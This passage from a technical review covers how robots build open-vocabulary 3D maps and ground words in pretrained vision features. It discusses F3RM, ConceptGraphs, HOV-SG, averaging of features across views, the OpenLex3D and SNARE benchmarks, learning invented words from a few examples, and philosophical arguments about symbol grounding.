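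A dense map can be built without dividing the scene into objects, so a mug's handle can keep its own feature. But dense maps use much more memory. A million points with features of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes per number, take about 4 gigabytes, while 200 objects with one such feature each take less than a megabyte. Most of the 4 gigabytes is repetition, because neighbouring points usually belong to the same thing. A search also returns a patch of high-scoring points, which the robot still has to turn into an object it can pick up.

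LERF, CLIP-Fields and F3RM replace the list of points with a learned function that takes a position and returns a feature. The robot can query this function at any position, including those between measured points, and memory use depends on the size of the function. But the system has to fit the function to each scene, and the function has no separate entry for the mug that the system could move or delete when someone takes the mug away.

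ConceptGraphs and HOV-SG store a graph in which each object is a node with its own points and a single feature. This makes the map easy to update, and Werby and colleagues report that HOV-SG's maps take 75% less space than dense ones. A graph can also record relations, and in ConceptGraphs a language model labels those between nearby objects, for example that one lies on the other. HOV-SG attaches objects to rooms and rooms to floors, so a robot asked for a towel in the upstairs bathroom can find the floor, then the room, then the towel. *FRAME* (2026) uses a version of HOV-SG that splits a request into room, category and attributes.

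A robot that uses a graph fixes the set of objects in it before receiving any request. If the segmentation joins a mug to its saucer, the graph holds them as one object with one feature, and no phrase can separate them. Gu and colleagues report that their system sometimes misses small or thin objects.

### F3RM, a robot demonstration from 2023

*Distilled Feature Fields Enable Few-Shot Language-Guided Manipulation* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that a robot can grasp objects with the help of such a field. Its system, F3RM, moved a camera on a selfie stick around a table and took 50 photographs in 1 minute 40 seconds. It then fitted a neural radiance field in 90 seconds. This is a function that gives the colour and density at each position in space, fitted so that views computed from it match the photographs.

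F3RM adds a feature f(x) to the function's output. To predict the feature of a pixel, it follows the line of sight through that pixel and adds up the features at sample points x₁, x₂, … along it:

F = w₁·f(x₁) + w₂·f(x₂) + …

The weights are large where the line meets a surface and close to zero in empty space or behind the surface. Training reduces the squared difference between F and the feature that CLIP or DINO gives for that part of the photograph. For CLIP, the team used MaskCLIP, which extracts patch features that can still be compared with text and needs no further training.

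For each task, such as grasping a mug by the handle, a person demonstrated two grasps in virtual reality. The system recorded the features at a fixed set of points around the gripper and averaged them over the two demonstrations. In a new scene, it searched for the gripper position and rotation whose surrounding features were most similar to that average. With unfamiliar objects among distractors, the robot succeeded in 39 of 50 trials with one version of CLIP, 34 with another and 31 with DINO. It succeeded in 27 with density alone, so geometry accounts for a good part of the result.

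The robot confused the target with objects that looked like those in the examples more often with DINO features than with CLIP features. With CLIP, it usually found the right object but held the gripper at a slightly wrong angle or position, which caused 21 of the 27 failures. These results reflect the first section's distinction between features for matching and features for grasping.

In a second experiment, a person named the object in free text. The robot grasped the right object and put it in a bin in 31 of 50 cases. It did best on objects from categories that the examples did not include, such as bowls (9 of 10). It succeeded in 7 of 10 cases each for colours and materials, and in 4 of 10 for spatial relations. Six of the 19 failures were poor grasps. Shen and colleagues attribute the other 13 to CLIP, which matched single words and lost the connection between them. When asked for a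 black screwdriver, for example, the system gave weight to other black things.

Fitting a scene has become faster since then. *LensDFF* (2025) reports that fitting took 3 minutes in its replication of F3RM, and that later methods need about 1 minute. These later methods represent the scene as 3D Gaussians, small blurred ellipsoids that together reproduce the photographs. A minute is still slow if people keep moving things on the table.

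### What happens when views are merged

All three stores have to combine features from several views. ConceptGraphs keeps a running average for each object. If an object has the feature f after n sightings and the next sighting gives z, its new feature is (n·f + z)/(n + 1). Man and colleagues average the features at each point. F3RM approximates an average without computing one explicitly. Its f(x) does not depend on the viewing direction, so it has one feature for each point. When several photographs give different features for that point, the value with the smallest total squared error is their mean.

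A small invented example shows what this does. Let a feature have three numbers, which stand for "mug", "handle" and "spoon", and let a robot see one mug from four sides. The handle is visible only in the first view, and a spoon behind the mug gets into the crop only in the fourth:

- view 1: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- views 2 and 3: (1, 0, 0)
- view 4: (0.8, 0, 0.6)

The average is (0.9, 0.15, 0.15), with a length of 0.925. The three phrases have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The table gives the cosine of each view with each phrase, then the results of the two ways of combining the views.

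| Phrase | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Highest score | Averaged feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| handle | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Averaging keeps what the views share and cuts anything that appears in only one of them to about a quarter of its strength. This helps with the spoon, which isn't part of the mug, but it weakens the handle just as much. Suppose a drawer knob scores 0.30 with "handle" from every side, and the real spoon scores 0.50 with "spoon". With averaged features, the robot finds the real spoon but picks the knob when asked for a handle. If it uses the highest score from any single view instead, it finds the handle but picks the mug when asked for a spoon.

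More views make both problems worse. With twenty views, a handle visible in only one contributes a twentieth of the average, while the highest score is more likely to come from a stray object or a badly cut crop. Neither rule separates real details from accidents, since each appears in a single view. A system needs other information to do that, such as whether the handle's points are connected to the mug in 3D.

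*The Bare Necessities* measured how much averaging loses. In ten rooms from the ScanNet++ collection, the averaged CLIP feature gave the right label for 13.0% of objects, and a vote among the views did so for 13.6%. But at least one view on its own gave the right label for 31.2% of objects. In eight scenes from Replica, another collection of scanned rooms, the figures were 11.8%, 11.1% and 25.1%.

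The gap is large, but no robot could close all of it. Reaching 31.2% would require knowing which view is right, and some views may match the right label among 1,687 by luck. A robot can choose the view with the highest score, but this brought no clear improvement. Neither did choosing the view with the lowest entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i. Entropy is low when a few labels have most of the probability. With so many labels, even a clear view of a laptop looks uncertain because its probability is spread over "laptop", "laptop bag" and "laptop case". Computing the entropy over a shorter list, such as 50 labels from Replica, raised accuracy by up to 5%.

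Werby and colleagues cluster the features of an object's points and keep the one closest to the centre of the largest cluster. In the example above, if views 2 and 3 formed that cluster, this would remove the spoon completely, but also the handle. *Relationship-Aware Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph for Task Reasoning* (Gassol Puigjaner, Zacharia and Alexis, 2026) keeps several features for each room, because CLIP features of one room vary a lot with the direction of the camera, but it uses a running average for objects. Keeping a few features per object would preserve the handle and take little extra memory, but the search would then need a rule for how much weight to give a match with only one of them.

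### How good the maps are

The length of the label list strongly affects reported accuracy. Gu and colleagues gave ConceptGraphs the category names of the Replica collection and measured an average accuracy of 40.6%. In *The Bare Necessities*, the same system reached 8% on Replica scenes with 1,687 labels. Other settings also differed between the two tests, but a short list of names that all occur in the collection makes the task much easier. A test with the long list is too strict if it accepts only one answer per object, since it counts "chair" as an error for a rolling chair.

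Kassab and colleagues designed OpenLex3D to avoid both problems. Four people labelled each object in 23 scenes, giving an average of 11 labels per object. The labels fall into four groups. Synonyms are correct names, such as "glasses" and "spectacles". Depictions name something shown on the object, such as a tree printed on a cushion. Visually similar labels name things that people could mistake for the object, such as "goggles" for glasses. Clutter covers the labels of neighbouring objects.

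The benchmark then scores a list of 1,000 to 3,000 labels against the map's features. It assigns each point to the best group found among the five highest-scoring labels. This is generous, since a point counts as correct if any of the five is a synonym. The table shows the approximate percentage of the objects' points in each group for the ScanNet++ scenes. It omits depictions and visually similar labels, which never exceeded 5%.

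| Map | Correct name | Neighbour's name | Unrelated name | Missing from the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptFusion (points) | 29 | 8 | 54 | 4 |
| OpenScene (points) | 16 | 23 | 36 | 22 |
| ConceptGraphs (objects, CLIP features) | 26 | 10 | 44 | 13 |
| ConceptGraphs (objects, captions) | 43 | 11 | 28 | 13 |
| HOV-SG (objects) | 40 | 16 | 30 | 8 |

The two versions of ConceptGraphs are the most informative pair because they use the same objects. One compares labels with the averaged CLIP feature, and the other compares them with a text feature of a short description written by GPT. Using the description raised the share of correct names from 26% to 43%. The images therefore contained enough information to name many more objects than the averaged CLIP feature allowed, although extracting it took a second, larger model. Kassab and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image features also capture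 an object's context, which makes confusions more likely.

The comparison between points and objects is less clear. ConceptFusion produced unrelated names most often, which Kassab and colleagues attribute to noisy features at single points. But in the tidier Replica scenes, OpenScene reached 44%, close to HOV-SG's 45%. Kassab and colleagues did not test learned fields.

Results for finding an object by name were much worse. They were scored from 0 to 100 by average precision, which counts a result only if its outline overlaps the true object sufficiently. The best systems reached 11.5 on Replica, 4.0 on ScanNet++ and 5.1 on HM3D, a collection of large buildings. For many requests, no object in the map overlapped the right one by even 25%. Those searches failed before the robot compared any words, so a better encoder alone would not fix them.

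OpenLex3D can't settle the question about merging. The system from *The Bare Necessities*, which selects one view instead of averaging, named only 11% of the ScanNet++ points correctly. But it also segments by geometry alone, and 38% of the points were missing from its map. The benchmark also doesn't label colours, materials or small parts such as cupboard handles, and averaging should do the most harm to parts.

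### Why one threshold does not suit every word

All these naming tests choose among several labels. When a person asks only for the mug, the robot has no other labels to compare and must decide which parts of the map are the mug. Keeping every part whose cosine similarity to the query exceeds a fixed threshold works badly. Engel, Rajeh and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* that this is partly because the features in a single scene share a strong common direction. In twelve ScanNet++ scenes, one axis accounted for 76.8% of the features' total squared length.

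Write the feature of a point as x = a·μ + d, where μ is the common direction and d is what distinguishes the point. Its score with a phrase t is then:

x · t = a(μ · t) + d · t

If a is similar throughout the scene, the first term is nearly the same for every point, so it hardly affects which point scores highest. But the term differs from word to word. Suppose it is 0.20 for "mug" and 0.12 for "whisk", and for both words the right object adds 0.10 and everything else adds 0.02. The mug then scores 0.30 against a background of 0.22, and the whisk scores 0.22 against a background of 0.14. Any threshold low enough to find the whisk also accepts every point in the scene as a mug, even though the robot ranks the right object first for both words.

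Engel and colleagues leave the stored features as they are and change the comparison in four steps:

1. They subtract 0.3·μ from every scene feature and every text vector, and restore the length to 1.
2. They rescale the text vectors so that the directions in which 45 generic words, such as "object", "surface" and "clutter", vary most count for less.
3. For each phrase, they average its 1,000 highest scores in the scene and subtract half of that average from all its scores.
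4. At each point, they subtract the score of the best-matching generic word and keep the point if the remaining margin is above a threshold.

The third step deals with the whisk directly. If the highest scores belong to the objects themselves, they average 0.30 for "mug" and 0.22 for "whisk". Subtracting half of each average leaves 0.15 for the mug and 0.07 for its background, and 0.11 for the whisk and 0.03 for its background. A threshold of 0.09 now separates each object from its background.

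The team tested this on seven methods that attach CLIP features to 3D Gaussians. For single phrases, the overlap between predicted and true regions improved for every method on all four datasets, though some gains were tiny. With Splat Feature Solver, one of the seven, the overlap rose from 26.7% to 34.5% on ScanNet, an older collection of scanned rooms, and from 22.6% to 24.4% on ScanNet++. On ScanNet++, the offset for each phrase and the comparison with generic words gave 24.0% by themselves. Subtracting the common direction alone lowered the overlap from 22.6% to 18.6%, so the common direction is only part of the explanation.

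Since the features did not change, the gains must come from the matching. The map already contained the information, but plain cosine similarity was a poor way to use it.

Calibration still doesn't remove the need for a threshold. Engel and colleagues used separate scenes to set one for each dataset and type of feature. For Splat Feature Solver, the best margin was −0.040 on ScanNet and −0.020 on ScanNet++. They asked only for things that were present in the scene, so they didn't test whether a robot could use the margin to report that there is no red mug.

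## Learning new names from examples, and whether that is grounding

A text search of a map works only for words that the text encoder has learned to connect with images. A workshop's own name for a part, or a family's name for a certain kind of dish, may not be among them. If not, someone has to show the robot a few examples. With a frozen encoder, the robot learns only a rule for applying the word, such as a prototype. The practical question is which words a robot can learn this way, and the philosophical one is whether it has grounded the word or only renamed a group that the encoder had already formed.

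### Teaching nonsense words

Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, taught words invented by Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", to simple learning rules that used frozen DINOv2-small features. The program treated each word as an arbitrary identifier and never passed it to a text encoder, so its meaning could come only from the example images. These were small photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

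The first trial used one word each for frogs, horses and ships. With five examples per word, the prototype rule named 59 of 60 new images correctly, and with ten examples it named all 60. When Vera replaced the features with random vectors, accuracy fell to 30%, about chance level for three words.

In this trial, each word matched a category that DINOv2 already separated fairly well. To test whether learning could go beyond such words, Vera made words that each covered two categories. Some joined similar categories, such as two related animals, and others joined categories that lie far apart in DINOv2's latent space. Each task had three words with five examples per word, and there were 30 tasks for each type of word. The table gives the percentage of new images named correctly. Guessing would give 33.3%.

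| What each word covers | Prototype | Nearest examples | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| one category | 94.3 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| two similar categories | 84.7 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| two moderately different categories | 65.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| two very different categories | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.5 |

The 53% in the last row is still about 20 points above chance, though Vera describes it as approaching chance. The three rules score almost the same in every row. The nearest-example rule declines as much as the others, so averaging very different examples into one prototype can't be the main cause of the decline.

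Vera also tested the reverse task, choosing an image for a given word, with sets of ten images in which the wrong ones looked similar to the right ones. Accuracy was much lower, and the choice of rule mattered more. For words that covered one category, accuracy was 46.5% with the prototype rule, 49.7% with the nearest-example rule and 61.6% with the linear classifier. For words that covered two similar categories, the figures were 30.6%, 38.0% and 44.8%. The frozen features therefore contained information about the right image that the prototype rule did not use.

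The prototype rule could also reject images that fitted none of its words. With the best threshold on cosine similarity, it accepted no images from unfamiliar categories but wrongly rejected 30% of those from familiar ones. A robot using this threshold would not bring an unfamiliar object when asked for a "slithy", but it would often report that there was no slithy when one was in front of it.

### Why some words are harder to learn

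Vera concludes that a word is easy to learn when the things it covers lie close together in the encoder's latent space. The table alone doesn't establish this, because other factors changed along with the distance.

When three words each name a single category, each category gets five examples. If each word names a pair of categories instead, there are six categories, and most get only two or three examples. This difference might explain much of the first drop, from 94.3% to 84.7%. It can't explain the later drops, because all the two-category tasks share it.

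The competing words may explain part of those results. Suppose "slithy" covers cats and dogs, and "mimsy" covers cars and trucks. If the rule misclassifies a cat as a dog, it still gives the right word. But if "slithy" covers cats and trucks, and "mimsy" covers dogs and cars, the same mistake produces the wrong word. Grouping very different categories under every word tends to put similar categories under competing words, which would lower accuracy even if the distance between categories that share a word did no harm.

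A second experiment largely removed both problems. It used CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and therefore 4,950 possible pairs. In each task, one word covered a pair and two other words covered one category each, so the number of categories was always four. Vera chose the single categories from outside the broader groups that the pair belonged to.

The experiment also separated likeness in appearance from likeness in meaning. Visual distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average DINOv2 features of the two categories. Semantic distance came from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds. The two distances were nearly unrelated (their correlation was 0.155), so Vera could sample 25 pairs for each of the four combinations. These were the percentages of images named correctly:

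| | Close in meaning | Distant in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Visually near | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Visually far | 82.4 | 82.2 |

Visual distance lowered accuracy by about five points, and semantic distance made no difference. In a regression with both, visual distance explained 24.5% of the variation that semantic distance left unexplained, while semantic distance explained 0.2% of what visual distance left unexplained. Vera wrote down the rules for interpreting the result before collecting the data, so the pattern is less likely to come from selective analysis.

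The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, at least for DINOv2-small, but its size is uncertain. The five-point drop is far smaller than the 32-point drop between similar and very different pairs in the first experiment. Vera attributes the difference to the choice of pairs, since the average visual distance was 0.59 in the near group and 0.78 in the far group. Averaging over three words also dilutes any loss, because only one of them covers a pair. However, the second experiment removed most of the similar competitors, and nobody has measured how much they contributed to the larger drop.

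Both experiments used small photographs of single objects and no robot. They did not test whether a robot that learned a word from five photographs of a mug would still apply it to the mug when seen from above, half hidden behind a kettle.

### A robot that groups its views before hearing a word

In Vera's experiments, a person chooses the examples and gives the word at the same time. But a young child often picks up a spoon long before anyone names it. In *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot*, Henry and Kennington (2024) tried to build a robot that also learns about objects before their names. They placed Cozmo, a small tabletop robot with treads and a camera, in a white enclosure of 76 by 51 centimetres with a toy cat and a toy elephant. In each run, the robot made 300 movements over about three hours. For each movement, it turned, drove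 up to 8 centimetres forwards or backwards, took a picture and returned to the centre.

The robot chose its movements with a simple model of curiosity, which worked in four steps:

1. Before a movement, the program predicted the feature of the next picture from the results of similar earlier movements.
2. After the movement, it compared the prediction with the feature of the actual picture.
3. It kept a record of how its predictions were changing for each range of angles and distances, and favoured the ranges in which it was learning most. About one movement in ten was random.
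4. When a range contained more than 30 pictures, the program split it in two, at the point that made the similarities among the pictures on each side as uniform as possible.

Each range that remained at the end was an unnamed category, a set of movements that led to similar views, such as close-ups of the elephant.

Henry and Kennington compared two ways of computing the features. The first used a detector called YOLO to find the object and CLIP's image encoder to encode it, then added the object's size and position in the picture to the feature. The second used Segment Anything to outline the object and DINOv2-small to encode it. They preferred the second in principle because it did not depend on category labels or captions.

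Both versions produced 16 categories. To see whether these were distinct enough to name, Henry and Kennington trained a small classifier for each category and tested it on pictures left out of training. The classifiers assigned the test picture to the right category in 5 of 16 cases with CLIP and 6 of 16 with DINOv2, compared with the one case expected from guessing.

With DINOv2, the classifiers chose the same category in nine of the 16 cases, and it was a category of views without an object. Henry and Kennington judged that six of the ten errors confused categories that looked alike, and they attributed three others to categories that were still forming. In the remaining case, Segment Anything failed to outline the cat at a distance, so the program stored a picture of a cat as an empty view. The method of choosing the right outline also depended on a brightness threshold they had set for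 the white enclosure, so it would not work in an ordinary room.

Sixteen categories are too many for two toys and a blank wall. Most of the confusions are harmless if the two categories show the same toy from slightly different positions, but a person teaching the word "cat" would then have to attach it to several categories. The study shows that a robot can collect its own examples and sort them roughly, which would save a person some work. No one taught the robot a word, so the study gives no evidence yet that names are easier to learn after this sorting.

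### Words whose members look different

Cozmo's cat and elephant are both toys, but it has no category for "toy", and nothing in the method would lead it to form one. Balls, dolls and building blocks are also toys, and they share a use but look little alike. The same is true of tools. Neither study tested such words, but Vera's results give some idea of what to expect.

The closest case is a word for two categories that are similar in meaning but look different. Accuracy for these was 82.4%, practically the same as for pairs that are similar in neither meaning nor appearance. Similarity in meaning therefore didn't help the learner, presumably because DINOv2's features do not represent it strongly enough. The accuracy is still good, so a robot can learn one word for two different-looking things if it sees examples of both.

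"Tool" is harder because it covers many kinds, and new ones keep appearing. Suppose a word covers m kinds of object, whose average features have length 1 and the same cosine c with one another. The cosine between the prototype of the word and any one of these kinds is then:

√( (1 + (m − 1)c) / m )

With c = 0.22, roughly the average for Vera's visually distant pairs, this gives 0.78 for two kinds and 0.55 for ten. If a new, eleventh kind of tool and a shoe each have a cosine of 0.22 with all ten known tools, both have a cosine of 0.40 with the prototype. Storing all the examples separately would raise the scores of the ten known kinds but would not separate the new tool from the shoe, and adding more examples would help only with tools that resemble one of them.

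A robot could instead learn "hammer", "screwdriver" and "saw" from examples, and then learn from a sentence that all of these are tools. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls this indirect verbal grounding. It depends on direct grounding, because the words in the sentence must already be connected to things. A language model can supply many such sentences. In the test of ConceptGraphs described earlier, GPT-4 was far more reliable than CLIP's features at finding objects from a description of their use.

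A robot could also learn what objects are for by using them. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. An orange is similar to a baseball in weight, texture and how it is handled, but like a banana, it has a peel and can be eaten. The answer depends on what one wants to do, but a frozen encoder gives each pair of pictures a fixed similarity, whatever the purpose.

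Some recent evidence supports this for verbs. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples that each contained a picture before an action, a sentence describing the action and a picture after it. Some versions of the model learned to predict only the sentence, while others also learned to predict one of the pictures. Predicting pictures helped with verbs more than with nouns, and most with verbs that name a result, such as "open" and "fill". A tool is partly defined by the results it produces, so similar training might help with the word "tool", but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

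### The relabelling objection

Even when a robot learns a word well, one can object that it has not grounded the word. The argument has three premises:

1. The encoder had already grouped similar things together before anyone introduced the word.
2. The robot therefore learned only which label belongs to which group.
3. Learning a label for an existing group does not ground a word.

If all three are true, a robot that correctly names every frog "slithy" has still not grounded "slithy".

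The first premise is largely true of Vera's experiments. Before the learner received any words, the average cosine distance was 0.57 to 0.70 between images of the same category and about 0.90 between images of different categories. Vera also trained several learners on separate sets of examples, with no contact between them. They all chose the same word for 93% of the test images, most likely because they used the same encoder. However, the groups were untidy, with a silhouette score of only 0.28, where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and 0 means groups that run into each other.

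The second premise is too strong, and Vera answers it with words for pairs of categories. DINOv2 has no single group for two categories that it places far apart, yet the learners could still acquire a word for both, with moderate success. The examples, not the encoder, determined which categories the word covered. But accuracy was highest when the word matched an existing group and declined as the word departed from one. The objection therefore describes the easiest cases well, since the encoder had already done most of the grouping in those cases.

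The third premise is the main philosophical claim. Vera replies that people, too, learn words with perception that already has a structure. Bisk and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Hespos and Spelke found that infants form categories before they have language, and that language later builds on these categories. An infant may be able to tell spoons from cups before hearing the word "spoon". If the third premise were true, the infant could not ground the word by learning that it applies to spoons. Few people would accept that, so grounding can't be ruled out just because the group existed before the word.

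The comparison goes no further than this, because infants and frozen encoders differ in other ways that might matter. Infants form categories partly by handling things, and Bisk and colleagues cite evidence that children have trouble transferring what they learn from picture books and tablets to physical objects. DINOv2 formed its groups from photographs that people had taken. A child's perception also keeps developing after the first words, while a frozen encoder stays the same. Vera looked for a smaller effect, in which learners who exchange labels come to represent a word more similarly. The average distance between their prototypes shrank by only about 0.0015.

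### What the two sides mean by grounding

Whether the third premise is true in some other form depends on what grounding requires. Harnad posed the classic version of this issue, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would find that each definition leads to more unknown signs, never to the things they stand for. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) quotes Harnad asking how symbols could be grounded "in anything but other meaningless symbols".

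Harnad's solution was to connect basic words with the senses. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023), a word rests on two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shape of what reaches the sense organs, and categorical representations keep the features that members of a category share. On this view, a group that exists before it is named is part of the solution. A DINOv2 prototype resembles a categorical representation, so "slithy" has at least a simple form of the sensory half of what Coelho Mollo and Millière call sensorimotor grounding.

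Harnad's full standard is much higher. It requires a robot's use of words and its interactions with the things they name, taken together, to be indistinguishable from a person's. Vera's learners and Cozmo are far from meeting it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that what matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for. In their view, sensorimotor grounding doesn't address this, because it connects a word with a sensory representation and leaves open what makes that representation about anything in the world. They raise the same difficulty for vectors that Harnad raised for symbols. They also distinguish referential grounding from connections among words, agreement between speakers about what they mean, and links to entries in a database.

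A second reply to the objection is that the features are causally tied to the world. Light from the frog reaches the camera and shapes the resulting feature, so the feature carries information about the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this connection is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't by itself represent fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that the system use the information, and that learning or selection have given the representation a function it can fail to perform. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so a cell that responds when there is no edge has made an error. Smoke has no such function, so its presence without fire is not an error.

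They conclude that CLIP's training does not ground its words by this standard, because they see nothing in it that would give the vectors the function of being correct about the world. Their example of successful grounding is an agent that Hill and colleagues built in 2020 for a simulated 3D room. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received the sentence "This is a dax". It then had to pick up a dax when told to, and was rewarded only if it took the right object. This gave the name a function that depended on the objects in the room.

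A word learned from five photographs falls between these two cases. The teacher's choice of examples sets a standard by which the robot can be wrong, since calling a horse "slithy" is a mistake. But in Vera's experiments the robot's answer has no consequences, and the prototype doesn't change after an error. A robot that fetched objects by name, and changed its prototype when a person rejected an object, would satisfy the requirements much more clearly, even with the same encoder and the same groups. When the groups formed doesn't matter on this account, since the edge-detecting cells also owe their function to a process that ended before the individual's first experience.

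The objection is strongest if grounding means taking part in communication. Bender and Koller defined meaning in 2020 as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough to answer in place of either person, although it has never seen a coconut and doesn't know what the two people want. A robot with a camera can see a coconut, but a prototype gives it no information about the people's intentions.

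Bisk and colleagues take a similar view and arrange the sources of language learning in five levels: a small collection of texts, the text of the internet, perception, action in the world, and social life. Vera's learners are at the level of perception. Cozmo moves, but Bisk and colleagues hold that a learner has not reached the level of action if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. That list would be fairly short for a robot that turns and drives a few centimetres in front of two toys. Neither system reaches the social level, which requires goals that the learner can achieve only by cooperating with a person.

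Some objectors may really be concerned with understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave that question aside, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks in response what referential grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding is useful for a kitchen robot because if a representation can be wrong about the mug, a person can correct it.

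## Properties, shapes, relations and particular objects

Category names are the easiest words to link to pretrained features. But in a kitchen with six mugs, people ask for "the red mug", "the mug with the wide handle", "the mug to the left of the kettle" or "my mug", and the word "mug" doesn't identify which one they mean. The robot needs different kinds of information for these phrases. A mug's colour is visible from almost any side, but its handle may be out of view, and its position relative to the kettle isn't a property of the mug alone.

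### Colour and shape

*Language Grounding with 3D Objects* (Thomason, Shridhar and colleagues, 2021) introduces SNARE, a benchmark that separates descriptions of appearance from descriptions of shape. Workers saw two rotating 3D models, usually of the same category, and were asked how to tell them apart. For a visual description, such as "classic armchair with white seat", they wrote what one object looks like. For a blindfolded description, such as "oval back and vertical legs", they imagined telling the objects apart without seeing them. Colour words made up 22% of the words in visual descriptions and 1% in blindfolded ones, while shape words made up 5% and 14%. The team kept a description only if most of the workers who checked it picked the right object.

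A model receives one description and pictures of two objects and must choose the object described, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The test objects come from 48 categories that are absent from the training data. Given one random view of each object, a small CLIP model used zero-shot chose correctly for 74.0% of the visual descriptions and 59.7% of the blindfolded ones.

Hidden parts do not seem to explain the lower score for blindfolded descriptions. If they did, showing all sides of the objects should help mainly with those descriptions. But when Thomason and colleagues combined eight views, taken every 45 degrees, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for visual descriptions (to 80.0%) and by only 1.7 points for blindfolded ones (to 61.4%). Even with pictures of the relevant parts, CLIP could not match them well with the words.

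Training helped more than extra views did. A model called MATCH keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small network to score an image feature against a text feature. With a single view, it reached 83.2% on visual descriptions and 68.0% on blindfolded ones. MATCH used the same frozen features, so they must have contained shape information that cosine similarity did not use.

LAGOR, the team's main model, takes two random views of each object as input. During training, it also predicts which of the eight angles each view came from, a task meant to make it represent the object in three dimensions. LAGOR's overall accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 76.4% for MATCH with two views, a small but statistically significant gain.

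The team also tested LAGOR on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm photographed two real objects from two positions, and the model had to choose the one that matched a description, such as a mug with a thin metal handle. LAGOR was right in 9 of 11 cases, and CLIP with one view in 7. A difference of two cases could easily be luck, and LAGOR had the advantage of both training and a second view. The trial does show that a model trained on rendered objects can work on camera images.

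Later models improved the scores by changing how they combine the views. Corona, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Voxel-informed Language Grounding*, added a network that predicts a coarse 3D volume from the pictures. To test whether the volume itself mattered, they replaced it with ordinary image features from the network's first stage. On the validation set, this lowered accuracy on blindfolded descriptions from 78.4% to 76.5% and left accuracy on visual ones almost unchanged, as expected if the predicted volume helps with shape.

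*Which One?* (Mitra, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports better results without 3D input. Its model, MAGiC, processes all views of both objects together with the words and merges the views only afterwards. It can therefore find a handle in the view that shows it and determine which of two handles is thinner. Removing either the comparison between objects or the joint processing of views lowered the validation score by 1.5 points. Adding features from a 3D model did not improve the results.

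The last model, DA4LG, adapts a copy of CLIP's image encoder to the task. Sun, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-Task Domain Adaptation for Language Grounding with 3D Objects* that DA4LG has the highest overall test score, 81.9%, against 81.7% for MAGiC. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Views | Visual | Blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 1 | 74.0 | 59.7 |
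| CLIP, zero-shot | 8 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| MATCH | 1 | 83.2 | 68.0 |
| MATCH | 8 | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| LAGOR | 2 | 84.3 | 69.4 |
| Corona and colleagues | 8 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
| MAGiC | 8 | 87.7 | 75.4 |
| DA4LG | several | 88.5 | 75.0 |
| People, all correct | all | 93.4 | 88.9 |

The last row counts the descriptions for which every worker chose the right object, so an average worker would score higher. With eight views and frozen CLIP features, MAGiC gained 14 points over zero-shot CLIP on blindfolded descriptions, and adapting the encoder did not increase that gain. Much of CLIP's weakness with shape therefore came from the matching. It is unclear whether the remaining gap to human performance comes from the features, the matching or the amount of training data.

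These results are now mostly of historical interest. The SNARE leaderboard has no entries after February 2024, and most of its models build on a small CLIP encoder from 2021, so these results do not show how well newer encoders represent shape.

### Several properties at once

A model can fail on a phrase with two properties even if it handles each property well. One reason is that it may not keep track of which property belongs to which object, which is called binding. If a text vector were the sum of its word vectors, "a red mug and a blue bowl" and "a blue mug and a red bowl" would have the same vector. According to Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), whom *FRAME* cites, CLIP behaves much like this when it compares text with images, but not when it compares text with text or images with images. F3RM made a binding error when asked for a black screwdriver.

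Encoding each object separately avoids mixing up the objects, but a single score can still confuse a full match with a partial one. Suppose, as a simplification, that an object's similarity to "the wooden chair" is the sum of a part for "chair" and a part for "wooden". In this invented example, the wooden chair has an unusual design and the plastic one is very typical:

| Object | "Chair" part | "Wooden" part | Single score |
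|---|---|---|---|
| wooden chair | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| plastic chair | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| wooden table | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The robot picks the plastic chair, because its typical shape more than makes up for the wrong material.

*FRAME* proposes to score each property separately. A language model first splits the request into properties and gives each a weight w. For each property a, a probe trained on frozen SigLIP features then estimates the probability s that an object has it. The final score is the weighted average:

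score = Σ wₐ·sₐ / Σ wₐ

If the probes give the wooden chair 0.90 for "chair" and 0.80 for "wooden", its average is 0.85. The plastic chair might get 0.98 and 0.10, for an average of 0.54. No probability can exceed 1, so being an especially typical chair no longer compensates for being plastic.

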